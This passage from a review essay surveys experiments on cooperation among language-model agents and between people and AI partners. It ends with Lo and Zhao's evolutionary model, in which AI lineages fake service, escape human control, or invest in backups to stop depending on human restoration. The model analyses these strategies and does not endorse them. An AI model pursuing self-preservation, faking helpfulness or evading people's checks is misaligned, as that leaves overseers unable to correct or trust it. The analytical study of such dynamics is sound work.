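Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer over the generations, Gemini 1.5 Flash groups improved little, and GPT-4o groups became less generous. By the tenth generation, a typical Claude strategy started by donating 62% and a typical GPT-4o strategy by donating 6%. Claude groups still failed to build cooperation in two of their five runs. In those two runs, first-generation agents donated 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups need a minimum level of initial generosity to build cooperation, though five runs are only weak evidence for this.

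When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, with no information about third parties, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. An agent that gave little to a miser then looked like a miser itself, because observers didn't know whom it had refused. In another version, donors could punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of theirs. With this option, Claude agents ended up somewhat richer on average, though they hardly ever used it, while Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

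Claude's generosity may have risen because generous agents survived more often, or because Claude tends to write a more generous strategy whenever it revises one. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) compares selection with random removal, using agents that solve arithmetic problems. When wrong answers cost money and rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts replaced bankrupt agents, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When agents were removed at random, it still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, that second rise could be chance, but it is half the size of the first. In the donor game, a similar drift from rewriting alone would look just like an evolving norm.

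### Villagers who vote on fishing rules

In the donor game, the prompt explains exactly how much a donor gives up and how much the recipient gains. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) left out such explanations in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents play villagers who fish from a shared lake. They are told that they must eat a fixed amount each day and that they die if their savings fall below zero, but not how the fish grow back.

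If S fish remain after a day's fishing, the lake gains r × S × (1 − S/300) fish. This growth is largest at S = 150, where ten villagers can each take 4.5 fish a day indefinitely in the rich lake (r = 0.6), but only 1.5 in the harsh lake (r = 0.2). A run ends when the lake is nearly empty or the first villager starves, so villagers can also end it by fishing too little.

Each round, an agent chooses how hard to fish and may name one villager to punish. It then rewrites its personal strategy, proposes a policy for the village and votes on everyone's proposals. All agents receive the winning policy word for word, and each judges for itself who has broken it. Agents also see how hard each of the others fished and how much each has earned. They can take these results into account, but they don't literally copy successful villagers the way agents in imitation models do.

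The agents had to infer how much fishing the lake could bear, so they could find the limit only by exceeding it. In one example from the rich lake, a village of DeepSeek-R1 agents began with a policy of fishing at full effort, supposedly to keep the lake full. By round 10 they had cut effort to 60%, and the policy stayed close to that level. A GPT-4o village also began at full effort but took until round 30 to reach 60%. Gupta and colleagues call GPT-4o conservative, yet in this example it cut back more slowly than DeepSeek-R1. Overfishing is harder to reverse in the harsh lake. If 50 fish are left and nobody catches any, the rich lake gains 25 fish in a day and the harsh lake gains about 8.

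In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 villages often survived all 50 rounds, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 villages lasted about 30. The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival there, compared with 2% for whether the villagers started out altruistic or selfish. Smaller models survived longer with selfish instructions, because altruistic villagers sometimes starved. In the harsh lake, smaller models collapsed early whatever their instructions, and larger ones lasted longer when they started out altruistic.

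Gupta and colleagues then tested three models with parts of the design removed. Villages lasted 16 rounds on average with neither voting nor information about others' results, 18 with only the information and 27 with only voting. The information probably helped so little because the villager who fishes hardest is the richest at first, while the damage comes later and falls on everyone. Voting didn't help every model. With only voting, GPT-4o villages lasted 17 rounds, while the other two models' villages averaged 32.

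A shared policy also doesn't guarantee survival. Claude Sonnet 4 agents ended with some of the most similar personal strategies of any model, but their villages didn't last especially long. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that similar behaviour alone doesn't show that a group has a norm, because a norm also requires shared expectations, which researchers have to make observable. The villages' written policies state an expectation, but an agent may vote for a policy and then ignore it.

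The researchers varied the villagers' initial attitudes but never sent selfish newcomers into a settled village, so we don't know whether its rules would survive them. They also didn't run the same game with the payoffs explained, which would have shown how much harder the game was because the villagers had to infer them.

More precise rules may help only when the shared resource is not too scarce. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents in another fishing game wrote their laws as short computer programs, which software checked before the vote. This raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but made no difference when scarcity was fatal.

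### Gossip about who helped

Vallinder and Hughes gave every donor an accurate record of the recipient's conduct. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the record with gossip. In its donation game, a donor can pay a cost c to give a stranger a larger benefit b. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism. Agents alternate between giving and receiving and never meet the same partner twice.

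Suppose donors help everyone except agents that, according to gossip, have refused to help a deserving stranger. An agent that helps loses c now and gains b in the next round, when it is the recipient. Helping is therefore worthwhile when the discount factor δ is at least c/b, much as Geng and colleagues found for Q-learning agents that always know a stranger's reputation. But if donors ignore gossip, a good reputation has no benefit, so nobody helping is also an equilibrium. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a selfish reason to help in that round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the first.

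The table shows how often agents helped when the prompt described an endless game with δ = 0.99. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
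| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip raised cooperation with every model, but not every group settled on helping. The results for Qwen3 and Gemini varied so much between runs that some groups must have helped almost always and others almost never, as one would expect in a game with two equilibria. The prompt described the game as endless, but the scores imply that each agent made only four donation decisions per run. The experiment therefore shows that gossip can start cooperation, but not that gossip can maintain it for long.

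When the prompt gave a fixed number of rounds, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even when agents could gossip, while some chat models went on helping. The reasoning models also helped less when δ was lower. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives, not less cooperative in general. This may partly explain why o1-mini contributed so little in the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where it considered only the current round. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found similar short-sightedness in small reasoning models. Several of them reciprocated more after a brief reminder to maximise their total payoff across all rounds. Small non-reasoning models often failed to retaliate at all, which made them easy to exploit.

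Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when selfish agents join the group. When one agent always refused to help and never posted a message, the others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two new agents always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the two liars because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

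Cooperation fell sharply when the researchers replaced the gossip messages with a bare 0 or 1, unless they told the agents what the numbers meant. Even with that explanation, several models did worse than they had with written messages. Unlike a single digit, a sentence can explain that a donor refused to help a known cheat.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) points out that cooperation in these gossip experiments relies on social reasoning the models had already learned in pretraining. The experiments therefore show that gossip can coordinate capable agents, but not that agents could learn the value of a reputation from their payoffs alone.

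### Strategies that compete over generations

Reputation and voting operate within a group of agents, but people can also replace agents that earn too little. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) modelled this replacement with strategies that four newer models wrote for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles, then turned them into code.

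A simulated population has 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. In every match, an agent draws a random strategy of its type and plays 1,000 rounds. Agents that earn more are more likely to be copied, and each copy replaces a random agent, until all 12 have the same attitude. The table shows how often that attitude was aggressive, over 500 runs with the plainest prompt. "Errors" means that each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

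| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| If earnings made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Aggressive agents usually lose because cooperative agents retaliate. With Claude's strategies, two cooperative agents earn 2.98 points a round each, two aggressive agents earn 1.00 each, and a cooperative agent paired with an aggressive one earns 1.89, as does its opponent. A lone aggressive entrant among 11 cooperative agents earns 1.89 while the others average 2.88, so it can take over only by luck. Errors weaken this defence because agents retaliate against them too.

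In the study's most striking result, aggression won 77% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash. That test included errors, an initial majority of aggressive agents and a prompt that disguised the game as an everyday situation such as a trade negotiation. Chance alone would have given 67% under those conditions, so the starting mix accounts for most of the result.

Better strategies don't necessarily lead to more cooperation. When Claude criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive ones went from earning 61% as much as the cooperative ones to 91%. From an equal start, aggressive strategies then won 23% of the time, up from 2%.

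Zúñiga Bolívar found that outcomes varied more between companies' models than between successive models from one company, though the two Gemini models differed clearly from each other. Each population contained strategies from only one model, so the models never competed directly. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four, whereas GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. In an earlier version of this prisoner's dilemma test, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies won 53% of the time, the same share as GPT-5.4 Mini's, so the change of game may explain much of the difference. These results don't prove that OpenAI's newer models are more cooperative in general.

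### Why larger groups turn selfish

Retaliation works well between two players because it affects only the one who defected. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups in which agents see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. They simulated 512 users, each of whom chooses one of three models and tells it to be selfish or collective. The model's strategies then play 20-round games. Users tend to copy the model and instruction of others who earn more, but they occasionally switch at random, so selfish users keep appearing.

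The table shows the share of users with collective instructions after 2,000 generations, and the group's total earnings on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
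| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In a group of four, a player who contributes one unit to the public good gets half of it back, and one defector noticeably lowers the number of cooperators that everyone sees. In a group of 64, the contributor gets back only 3%, and one defector hardly changes the number. An agent can punish a defector only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the cooperators. Selection can also favour cooperation in small groups, because some of them happen to consist entirely of collective users and earn a lot.

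The selfish version of GPT-5.4 Mini did best in the large groups, with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. Yet the same model's populations were the most cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. Both results can hold because its selfish strategies almost always defect, which earns little against a partner who retaliates but a lot in a large group where nobody can single out the defector. So a model's record in two-player games may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a large group.

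Zúñiga Bolívar wondered whether selection method or population size explained why Willis and colleagues found so much less cooperation. Group size clearly explains much of the difference, because when Willis and colleagues changed only that, cooperation fell in all three games. Their agents also couldn't gossip, vote or identify anyone. Formal agreements are another possible remedy. In *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, recent models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas, and contracts and outside mediators worked best.

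### Human-like averages, different individuals

Even when a group of models cooperates about as much as people do, its members may behave quite differently from individual people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large experiment in which people had played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They had nine open models play the same game on a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. They then compared Llama 4 with people in more detail, because its average cooperation came closest to theirs.

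Cooperation among the Llama agents fell early and then levelled off, as it did in the human groups. It also reached similar levels on the grid and on an irregular network, where some players had many more neighbours than others. The match with the human groups is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had picked the best-matching model out of nine, and the others produced very different levels of cooperation.

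The Llama agents reproduced the behaviour of individual players less well. On the grid, people cooperated 37% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The Llama agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. On the irregular network, a simulation in which everyone cooperated at random with the same probability reproduced the distribution of human behaviour slightly better than Llama did, though it had the advantage of using the human average.

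The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently than people did. On the grid, the probability that a Llama agent would cooperate again after cooperating differed from the human probability by about 39 percentage points on average. After defecting, the agents responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way to people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some results closer to the human data, but the agents' decision rules still didn't match people's.

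A researcher who used these agents to predict how people would respond to a new rule or a selfish neighbour could therefore be badly wrong, even though the simulation reproduced the average. Such predictions depend on how individuals react, and the agents differed most from people in those reactions.

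## Language-model partners in games with people

Simulated players react differently from people, so they can't show how people would treat a language model as a partner. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty, but most of the machines they have tested couldn't hold a conversation. A language model can make promises and explain its plans, so people might treat it more like a human partner.

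### Fair agents and agents that always cooperate

Wang, Song and colleagues tested this with 1,152 students in China. They first reported the results in *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024) and published the final version in 2026 as *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each round with a new partner. Both players got 70 points if they both cooperated and 40 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. Before choosing, each player sent two messages to the other.

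The agents ran on GPT-4 and differed only in a short description in the prompt. The description told the cooperative agent to care about its partner's payoff and feelings, and the selfish agent to care only about its own payoff. It told the fair agent to value fairness and both players' payoffs, but to give its own some priority. No prompt told an agent which action to choose.

Half of the participants knew whether their partners were people or machines, and the other half knew only that either was possible. The table shows how much less people cooperated with each agent than with human partners, in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the reported effect sizes for participants who knew what their partners were, shows how often the agent defected after both sides had agreed to cooperate.

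| Agent | Gap when people knew | Gap when they didn't know | Agreements the agent broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 3.8 | 2.2 | about 10% |
| Cooperative | 16.9 | 6.3 | almost none |
| Selfish | 26.5 | 12.5 | about 70% |

When people knew, the gaps were 0.11 standard deviations for the fair agent, 0.52 for the cooperative one and 0.97 for the selfish one. Only the fair agent's gap was not statistically significant.

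People's lower cooperation is harder to explain with cooperative agents than with selfish ones, because the cooperative agents almost always cooperated. Defecting against a cooperating partner earns a player 10 extra points and leaves the partner with 60 fewer. People who would feel bad about doing that to a person may not mind doing it to a machine. On scales from −3 to 3, participants rated cooperative agents 2.4 for trustworthiness and −0.1 for intelligence, and fair agents 1.5 and 0.5. People who rated the machines as more intelligent also cooperated with them more, but trustworthiness made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other ratings.

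In simulations without messages, the fair agent cooperated 96% of the time with a program that always cooperated and 41% of the time with one that always defected. People never met the same agent twice, so fear of retaliation can't explain why they cooperated with the fair agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents seemed more like people, who are often willing to cooperate but not with someone who won't.

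It is less certain how closely the fair agent matched a human partner, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points less cooperation with the agent than with people to 5 points more. People agreed to cooperate with fair agents in 87.5% of rounds, compared with about 80% with other people, but they broke their agreements with agents more often. Some of the machine penalty therefore remained after people had agreed to cooperate, and the fair agents partly made up for it by reaching more agreements.

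The treatments also took place in different cities. Among participants who knew what their partners were, those with fair agents were in Xi'an and the rest were in Kunming, so differences between the students could have affected the results. Among those who didn't know, the groups with fair agents and with human partners were both in Xi'an, and the gap between them was again small, which supports the finding that fair agents matched human partners. The evidence against the cooperative agent is weaker among participants who didn't know, because the gap of 6.3 points was significant in only one of the team's two tests.

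### Broken promises and beliefs about other people

Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most when agents occasionally broke their promises. In their fitted curve, cooperation peaks when agents break about 18% of their promises. For example, a person who cooperates 40% of the time when agents break no promises would cooperate about 46% of the time at the peak. Beyond the peak, cooperation falls well below its level with no broken promises.

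The team acknowledges that this is a correlation, and there is reason to doubt that broken promises helped, because the curve combines all three kinds of agent. Cooperative agents almost never broke promises, so they dominate the left end of the curve, and fair agents dominate the part just to the right. The initial rise may therefore reflect something else that made people prefer fair agents, such as their messages. To test whether broken promises matter, researchers would have to make otherwise identical agents break them at random.

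At the end of the experiment, participants guessed how often other participants had cooperated, and earned a bonus for a correct guess. Those who had played with fair agents gave the highest guesses, even compared with those who had played with people. Guesses varied widely among those who had played with cooperative agents. Participants who thought others cooperated more also cooperated more themselves, and this was the strongest correlation in the survey.

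Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents established a cooperative norm. But people who played with machines never saw another participant make a choice, so they may have assumed that others chose as they did. People who played with each other had watched ten partners choose, and many of those partners had broken their word. Their lower guesses about others' cooperation may have been better informed, since people cooperated no more with fair agents than with one another.

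### A partner that stays and remembers

When partners change every round, an agent can't later reward or punish a partner for what they did. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) kept partners together for a whole game. In it, 234 people in Britain played seven games, most of them with GPT-5.2. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. If both players cooperated, each got 30 points, and if both defected, each got 17. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. The agent could respond to everything its partner had done and written in the current game, but it had no memory of earlier games.

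One group of participants couldn't chat with the agent, a second chatted with it once before each game, and a third chatted with it before every round. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round. The table shows how often participants cooperated, followed by estimates of how many followed each strategy.

| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat per game | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
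|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Never cooperate again after a defection | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Punish a defection for two rounds | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points. The agent's behavior hardly changed, since it opened about nine in ten games or more with cooperation, with or without chat. People cooperated more, probably because the agent usually told them that it would cooperate as long as they did and defect if they defected.

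Against a partner who stops cooperating for good after a defection, someone who always cooperates earns 30 × 5 = 150 points in an average five-round game. Someone who always defects earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, or 105 in total. The 40% of people who always defected when they couldn't chat with the agent probably lost money by doing so, because the agent almost always retaliated. When people could chat with it, practically nobody always defected.

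Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people tend to reciprocate with a person but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. Their evidence for unconditional cooperation with the AI is thin. All the strategies in the table except constant defection prescribe cooperation until somebody defects. When people chatted with the agent every round, only 16% of rounds came after a defection, so the data can hardly show whether people would never retaliate or just never had a reason to. The difference in unconditional cooperation was also not quite statistically significant.

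The researchers also report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. The figure for threats describes the agent better than the people. It is based on 108 cases from both players' messages in the games with chat every round. People made only about 14 threats in those games, so nearly all of the 108 must have come from GPT-5.2. The agent seems to have been more forgiving than its messages suggested, at least when it could talk with its partner before the next round.

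Cooperation with the agent was 8 points higher than with a person, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. There was no sign of a machine penalty, but the comparison isn't exact because the two groups played at different universities, and people had 120 seconds to chat with the agent but only 40 with each other. The experiment also had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether conversation removed a penalty or there would have been none in this game anyway.

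### Less generosity without a conversation

People may cooperate less with machines because a machine has no use for money. To rule this out, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had ChatGPT decide for real people, who received the earnings. The 2,905 players in the main experiment played five games without talking to their partners. The table compares the players' choices when their partner decided and when ChatGPT decided for their partner.

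| Game and choice | Person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperate | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt, cooperate | 76% | 70% |
| Trust game, trust the partner | 74% | 62% |
| Coordination game, make the most common choice | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game, average offer | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Receivers in the ultimatum game also raised their acceptance thresholds from 4.12 to 4.17 when ChatGPT made the offer. People were somewhat less generous to ChatGPT and slightly stricter with it. In Cimpeanu and Stewart's model, by contrast, simulated people end up fair to machines but selfish to each other.

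When people didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions, they behaved much as they did with a person, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. This gives people who use such an agent a reason to hide that they're using it. Participants delegated slightly more of their decisions when the other player couldn't tell (41%) than when the other player could (38%). Adjusting ChatGPT's decisions to its user's stated preferences didn't make the other players more generous.

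The penalty may also depend on the country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, who each played a single prisoner's dilemma or trust game. Americans felt bad about exploiting a cooperative person but not a cooperative machine, while people in Japan felt much the same about both. The researchers had expected people in Japan to exploit machines too, though possibly less. The Japanese data are from 2021, before most people had talked to a language model, and the American data are from an earlier study, so attitudes in both countries may have changed since.

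### When nobody can tell who did what

In a group, people may not know which contributions came from a machine. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and a simple program in each group for ten rounds of a public goods game. They told some groups that the program was an AI and others that it was a person. Everyone had 100 tokens a round and saw only the group's total contribution.

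Average contributions in the two conditions differed by 0.4 tokens, and the confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about 4 tokens. People contributed more after rounds in which the others gave more, whatever the program's label. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that people responded to the group's behaviour rather than to the label, and they limit this conclusion to groups where nobody can see individual contributions.

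That limit matters because the program's own strategy had no detectable effect either. In some groups it gave all 100 tokens every round, in some it gave nothing, and in some it matched the previous round's average. If people hardly reacted to whether their partner gave everything or nothing, it isn't surprising that they didn't react to its label. The analysis also treats the three people in each group as independent, although they influenced each other, so the true margin of error is probably wider.

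### From bots to people

An agent can also affect how people treat each other afterwards. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 Americans play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one partner and then ten with another. The first partner was always a simple program, but the researchers told some participants that it was a person. The second was nearly always a real person.

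People who thought they had played with a bot cooperated less with their second partner. By the reported odds, someone who would cooperate 60% of the time after playing with a supposed person would cooperate 42% of the time after a supposed bot in the first experiment and 53% in the second. The smaller drop, in the second experiment, is more reliable. In the first experiment, both players in a pair had had the same kind of first partner, which could magnify the effect, and people who had played with a bot were more likely to suspect that their new partner wasn't real either.

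The program's behaviour also affected how people played the next game. In the second experiment, people whose first partner had played tit-for-tat began the next game more cooperatively than people whose first partner had chosen at random. A partner that always cooperated had a similar but smaller effect. Both benefits had faded by the middle of the game. After a partner that always defected, cooperation declined and stayed lower. The effects were about as strong when people thought the first partner was a bot as when they thought it was a person. People who had played with a tit-for-tat bot even started out more cooperative than people who had played with a supposed person choosing at random.

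Harrell and Traeger think that people feel less empathy towards bots and bring some of that attitude to their next partner. Participants reported less empathy when they expected to play with a bot, which statistically explains part of the drop in cooperation. But every participant had a first partner, so we can't tell whether bots made people less cooperative than usual or partners they believed were human made them more cooperative. The bots also couldn't talk, and nobody has run the same test with a language model that people have come to cooperate with.

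### What an adaptive agent would need to do

Retaliation alone doesn't seem to remove the machine penalty. In Harrell and Traeger's second experiment, people cooperated less with a tit-for-tat bot than with a supposed person who played identically. Conversation alone isn't enough either. Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents talked fluently and kept their word, yet people cooperated with them less than with each other. GPT-5.2 combined retaliation with conversation. It told people that its cooperation depended on theirs and largely acted accordingly, and people cooperated with it at least as much as with a person. These studies differ in country and game, so the comparison is only suggestive.

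An adaptive agent meant to keep people cooperating should therefore probably start by cooperating, say how it will respond to defection, and respond to each partner's own conduct. It should also be ready to cooperate again, because a long punishment harms both sides. It doesn't need to hide that it is a machine, and these experiments provide no good reason for it to break promises. In a large group, it would also need some way to make its contributions visible so that people could respond to them.

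None of these agents learned from the people it played with, beyond what it could read in its prompt. GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-5.2 kept the same parameters during the games, and the other partners followed fixed programs. Participants also had no reason to defect in order to train an agent, unlike the receivers who refused offers for that purpose in the experiments of Treiman and colleagues.

Retraining could change the results, since the language models of Piche and colleagues became greedy when trained to earn points for themselves. If two in five people really cooperate unconditionally with an agent they can talk to, the agent could earn 37 points a round from them by defecting, compared with 30 by cooperating.

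## Models in which people and AI both change

Most models of hybrid populations let only one side change. In the ultimatum game of Song and colleagues, people imitate each other while the AI agents follow a fixed rule, and Koster's team retrained its planner on new human data only between experiments. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, let both sides change. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), they model a human and an AI population that affect each other's growth without exchanging offers. They study which AI systems multiply and whether helping people makes them multiply faster.

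### Serving people as insurance

An "instance" is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a model. Instances that share a policy, such as the copies of one model family, form a lineage. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year, an instance gains resources. It can use them all to create new instances, or give up a share c of them to provide a service to people. Each instance serves people with probability f, and its copies inherit that probability.

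The instances of a lineage also share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them at once. After such a failure, people restore each instance with probability s if it served them and 1 − s if it did not. At s = 0.5, an instance's behavior doesn't affect its chance of being restored, and at s = 1, people restore only the instances that served them, and all of those.

If people help only after failures, the lineage's average growth per cycle is

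G(f) = p × ln[f(sH + A) + (1 − f)((1 − s)H + A)] + (1 − p) × ln[m(1 − cf)].

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in a cycle, and m is the number of instances that an instance serving nobody leaves behind in an ordinary cycle. After a failure, each instance leaves A instances through the lineage's own recovery, and H more if people restore it. Growth multiplies from cycle to cycle, and logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the lineage with the highest G ends up the largest.

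The table below uses p = 0.05, c = 0.10, m = 2, s = 1, H = 1 and A = 0, as in one of Lo and Zhao's simulations. Its last column gives each lineage's size after 19 ordinary cycles and one failure, scaled so that the largest is 100.

| Instances serving people | Growth factor, ordinary cycle | Growth factor, failure | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | extinct |
| 25% | 1.95 | 0.25 | 82 |
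| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 72 |

Serving people lowers the average number of copies an instance leaves, from 0.95 × 2 = 1.90 if it never serves them to 0.95 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.76 if it always does. But failures hit all instances at once, so a lineage in which nobody serves people disappears at the first one. Like insurance, serving people leaves a lineage with fewer copies in ordinary cycles but lets it survive a failure.

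With s = 1 and A = 0, raising f slightly adds growth at the rate p/f through failures and removes it at the rate (1 − p)c/(1 − cf) through ordinary cycles. The best amount of insurance is where the two rates are equal, at f = p/c, which is 50% here.

All of this depends on people restoring the instances that served them. If service only made people richer and better able to support AI in general, rival lineages would gain just as much without serving. People can also reward good conduct in ordinary cycles, which may make insurance unnecessary. With 90% accuracy, a reward worth 12.5% of an instance's ordinary income makes up for what the instance loses by serving, and selection favours lineages in which every instance serves.

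### When the insurance stops paying

For imperfect accuracy and some self-recovery, the best share is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative. The middle term is the help that reaches instances that did nothing to earn it. The last term is the lineage's ability to recover without people.

In the example, with no self-recovery, the share falls from 50% to 38% when accuracy falls to 90%, and it reaches zero when accuracy is about 74%. People at that accuracy still restore helpful instances almost three times as often as the others, but this preference doesn't affect which lineage wins.

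If people are perfectly accurate, service disappears once A/H reaches p/((1 − p)c), or about 0.53. A lineage therefore stops serving people once it can recover about half as well alone as with their help. When failures are rarer, both conditions for service are harder to meet. At p = 0.02, people need an accuracy of more than 86%, and self-recovery must stay below about 20% of the recovery people provide.

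Lineages can become less dependent on people by investing in their own recovery. In the example, an instance that serves gives up a tenth of its income and gets one extra copy after a failure, a rate of ten copies per unit of income. If spending on backups yields more than ten copies per unit, selection favours putting the whole premium into backups, and service drops to zero at once. Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology if people can restore only a fixed total number of instances. If a lineage's own recovery is a tenth as good as people's help, growth of a little more than fivefold is enough to end service.

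The calculation also assumes that instances of a lineage choose independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Lo and Zhao also analyse the opposite extreme, in which all instances do the same thing in each cycle. The lineage then can't have some instances serve while others don't, so selection favours either constant service or none. In the example, service then ends when self-recovery reaches 16% of people's help, instead of 53%.

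People might try to restrict selfish systems directly, but harsher penalties aren't always better. In an example without failures, service reduces an instance's copies by 10%, faking it by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. If people misjudge one instance in ten, real service does best only when the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's copies. Selfishness does best below that range, and faking does best above it because people sometimes punish honest instances by mistake.

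### Leaving the checking to others

Finding out which instances deserve restoring takes effort, so Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check and those who restore instances at random. The accuracy that AI lineages face is the average over both groups.

If checkers never make mistakes, about 49% of the population must check to reach 74% accuracy in the example. With fewer checkers, no instance serves people, so the checkers' effort gains them nothing. With more, instances do serve people, but those who don't check may benefit too. If everyone benefits equally, checkers always do worse than the rest, and checking dies out however common it was at first. Instances then stop serving people.

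Checking can persist if some of the benefit goes only to those who check. Suppose this private benefit would be worth four times the effort of checking if every instance served people. Checking is then worthwhile when more than a quarter of instances serve people, which happens when more than about 66% of people check. Checking spreads above that level and declines below it, assuming that AI's overall influence on people stays the same.

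Strict receivers in the ultimatum game face much the same problem when a proposer responds only to the average. Song and colleagues' Discriminatory proposers avoid this problem by paying each strict receiver directly.

People change very slowly in Lo and Zhao's model, because they inherit the habit of checking and human generations last 25 to 30 years. Real people could learn to check within weeks, or pay an inspector to do it. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change their results.

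### How each population affects the other

In the model, the human population grows at its own rate plus an effect from AI. Instances that serve people raise human growth, the others lower it, and both effects strengthen as the number of instances per person rises. If benefit and harm are equally strong and AI's influence has no upper limit, at least half of the instances must serve people to keep the human population from shrinking. With 90% accuracy, the share that serves people settles at 38% or less in the example lineages. Selection then keeps some instances serving people, but too few, and if AI can also outgrow people without their help, the human population falls towards zero.

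Lo and Zhao also let people's capacity to restore AI grow with the human population. More people then make service more valuable to AI lineages, and more service helps the human population grow. The same feedback can also reduce both. In 52% of 1,000 simulations with identical settings, service reached the level people needed within ten human generations. Early failures helped because they held back the AI population while people's capacity was still growing. In the model, lineages that can't recover alone never drive people to extinction, because a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, which reduces the harm they do.

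Nobody has measured the quantities that determine which of these outcomes occurs. Lo and Zhao assume that instances that serve nobody harm human population growth, and they have no record of shared failures to estimate p from. They drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative. Service alone was sufficient in 2.4% of the combinations, and in 36% when people also gave a reward of 20% in ordinary cycles. They warn against reading either figure as a probability.

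They also usually assume that AI lineages reach their best share immediately, but in their own simulations, populations that mostly served people at the start took a median of 600 to 2,200 cycles to get close to it. At 50 cycles per human generation, that is at least 300 years. The thresholds therefore show the direction of selection, but accuracy and self-recovery would probably change many times before the population reached that share.

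### Learners, judges and teammates

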